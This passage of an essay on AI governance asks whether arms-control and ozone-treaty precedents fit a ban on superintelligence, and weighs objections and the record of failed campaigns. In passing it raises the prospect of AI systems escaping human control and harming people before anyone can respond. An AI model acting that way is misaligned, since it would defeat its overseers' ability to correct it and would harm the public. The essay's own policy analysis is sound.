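Few companies could build superintelligence, just as few companies made the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. A treaty among willing countries, like the one banning landmines, would leave out the two that matter most, the United States and China, although some of the willing countries are suppliers to the chip industry.

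Writers who want binding rules on AI mostly look to arms control for a model. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) names the treaties on nuclear proliferation and chemical weapons as the best precedents, because both combine legal obligations with technical inspections. But the nuclear proliferation treaty let five countries keep their bombs, which was tolerable because they could control them. An AI treaty that let the leading countries keep building superintelligence would not reduce the danger.

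*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), which is about military AI more broadly, uses the nuclear comparison for three reasons: the stakes are similar, rival superpowers have a long record of verifying each other's promises, and AI researchers already know the basic ideas of deterrence. The record of verification is a good reason. Familiarity with deterrence makes the analogy easier to explain but no more accurate, and the paper concedes that no historical analogy fully captures AI.

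Nuclear inspectors can also measure the properties of enriched uranium, but there is no agreed test for whether an AI system could escape control. In a 2023 study of nuclear verification, cited in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Mauricio Baker was cautiously hopeful about monitoring the specialised chips that large AI systems need. He thought the difficulties could be reduced to a level that nuclear arms control had managed, but only if governments developed the tools and a basic inspection system well in advance.

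Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject the comparison with weapons altogether. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" treats AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, which spreads gradually and stays under human control. They argue that limits on who can build it would be hard to enforce and would concentrate power, and they prefer to strengthen society's defences. If they are right about control, a treaty against superintelligence would give up large benefits to prevent something unlikely. Katja Grace of AI Impacts made a narrower objection in *Time* in 2023, arguing that AI is not an arms race because the winner of an arms race ends up safer than the loser, which may not be true of AI.

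The biggest difference between superintelligence and these earlier dangers is probably how visible the harm is. Scientists measured ozone loss while there was still time to reverse it. People who fear superintelligence think its first unmistakable harm could come too late for anyone to respond, so they can't count on a similar warning. The Hugging Face break-in gave them an example to cite, but it killed nobody. Governments have occasionally acted before victims appeared. In 1995 they banned laser weapons designed to blind soldiers, before any army had regularly used them, and the United States, Russia and China all joined. But armies gave up very little by agreeing, while AI companies could have to give up the enormous profits they expect.

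Specialised AI may be campaigners' counterpart to the ozone-friendly refrigerator. They say it could supply new medicines and other benefits without the risks of superintelligence. If companies came to believe that, a ban on superintelligence would cost them much less. The leading companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on the opposite assumption.

### The campaigns that few people study

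Historians write more about campaigns that won something or at least drew large protests. Even the nuclear freeze campaign, which did not win a freeze, was one of the largest American protest movements of its time. The British campaigns that evaluators compared with ControlAI's were also well known and mostly successful. Studying only such cases will show that they had moving stories, famous supporters and simple demands, but not how many forgotten campaigns had all three.

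Past failures can resemble the present case more closely than the successes do. In 1946 the United States proposed putting all dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. It wanted to keep its bombs until inspections were running, the Soviet Union wanted them destroyed first, and the talks collapsed. Both governments understood what an atomic bomb could do, so better public explanation would not have saved the plan. In 1928 the leading powers, including Germany and Japan, signed a pact renouncing war, but it had no means of enforcement, and by 1939 several of them were at war in Europe.

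The political scientist Charli Carpenter is one of the few researchers to have studied causes that failed to gain support. In her 2014 book *"Lost" Causes*, she found that much depended on whether a few influential organisations adopted an issue, and that they often turned down serious problems because these fitted poorly with their own work or their partners'. A fairer test of what works would list campaigns at their launch, before anyone knew which would succeed, and follow them all for twenty years.
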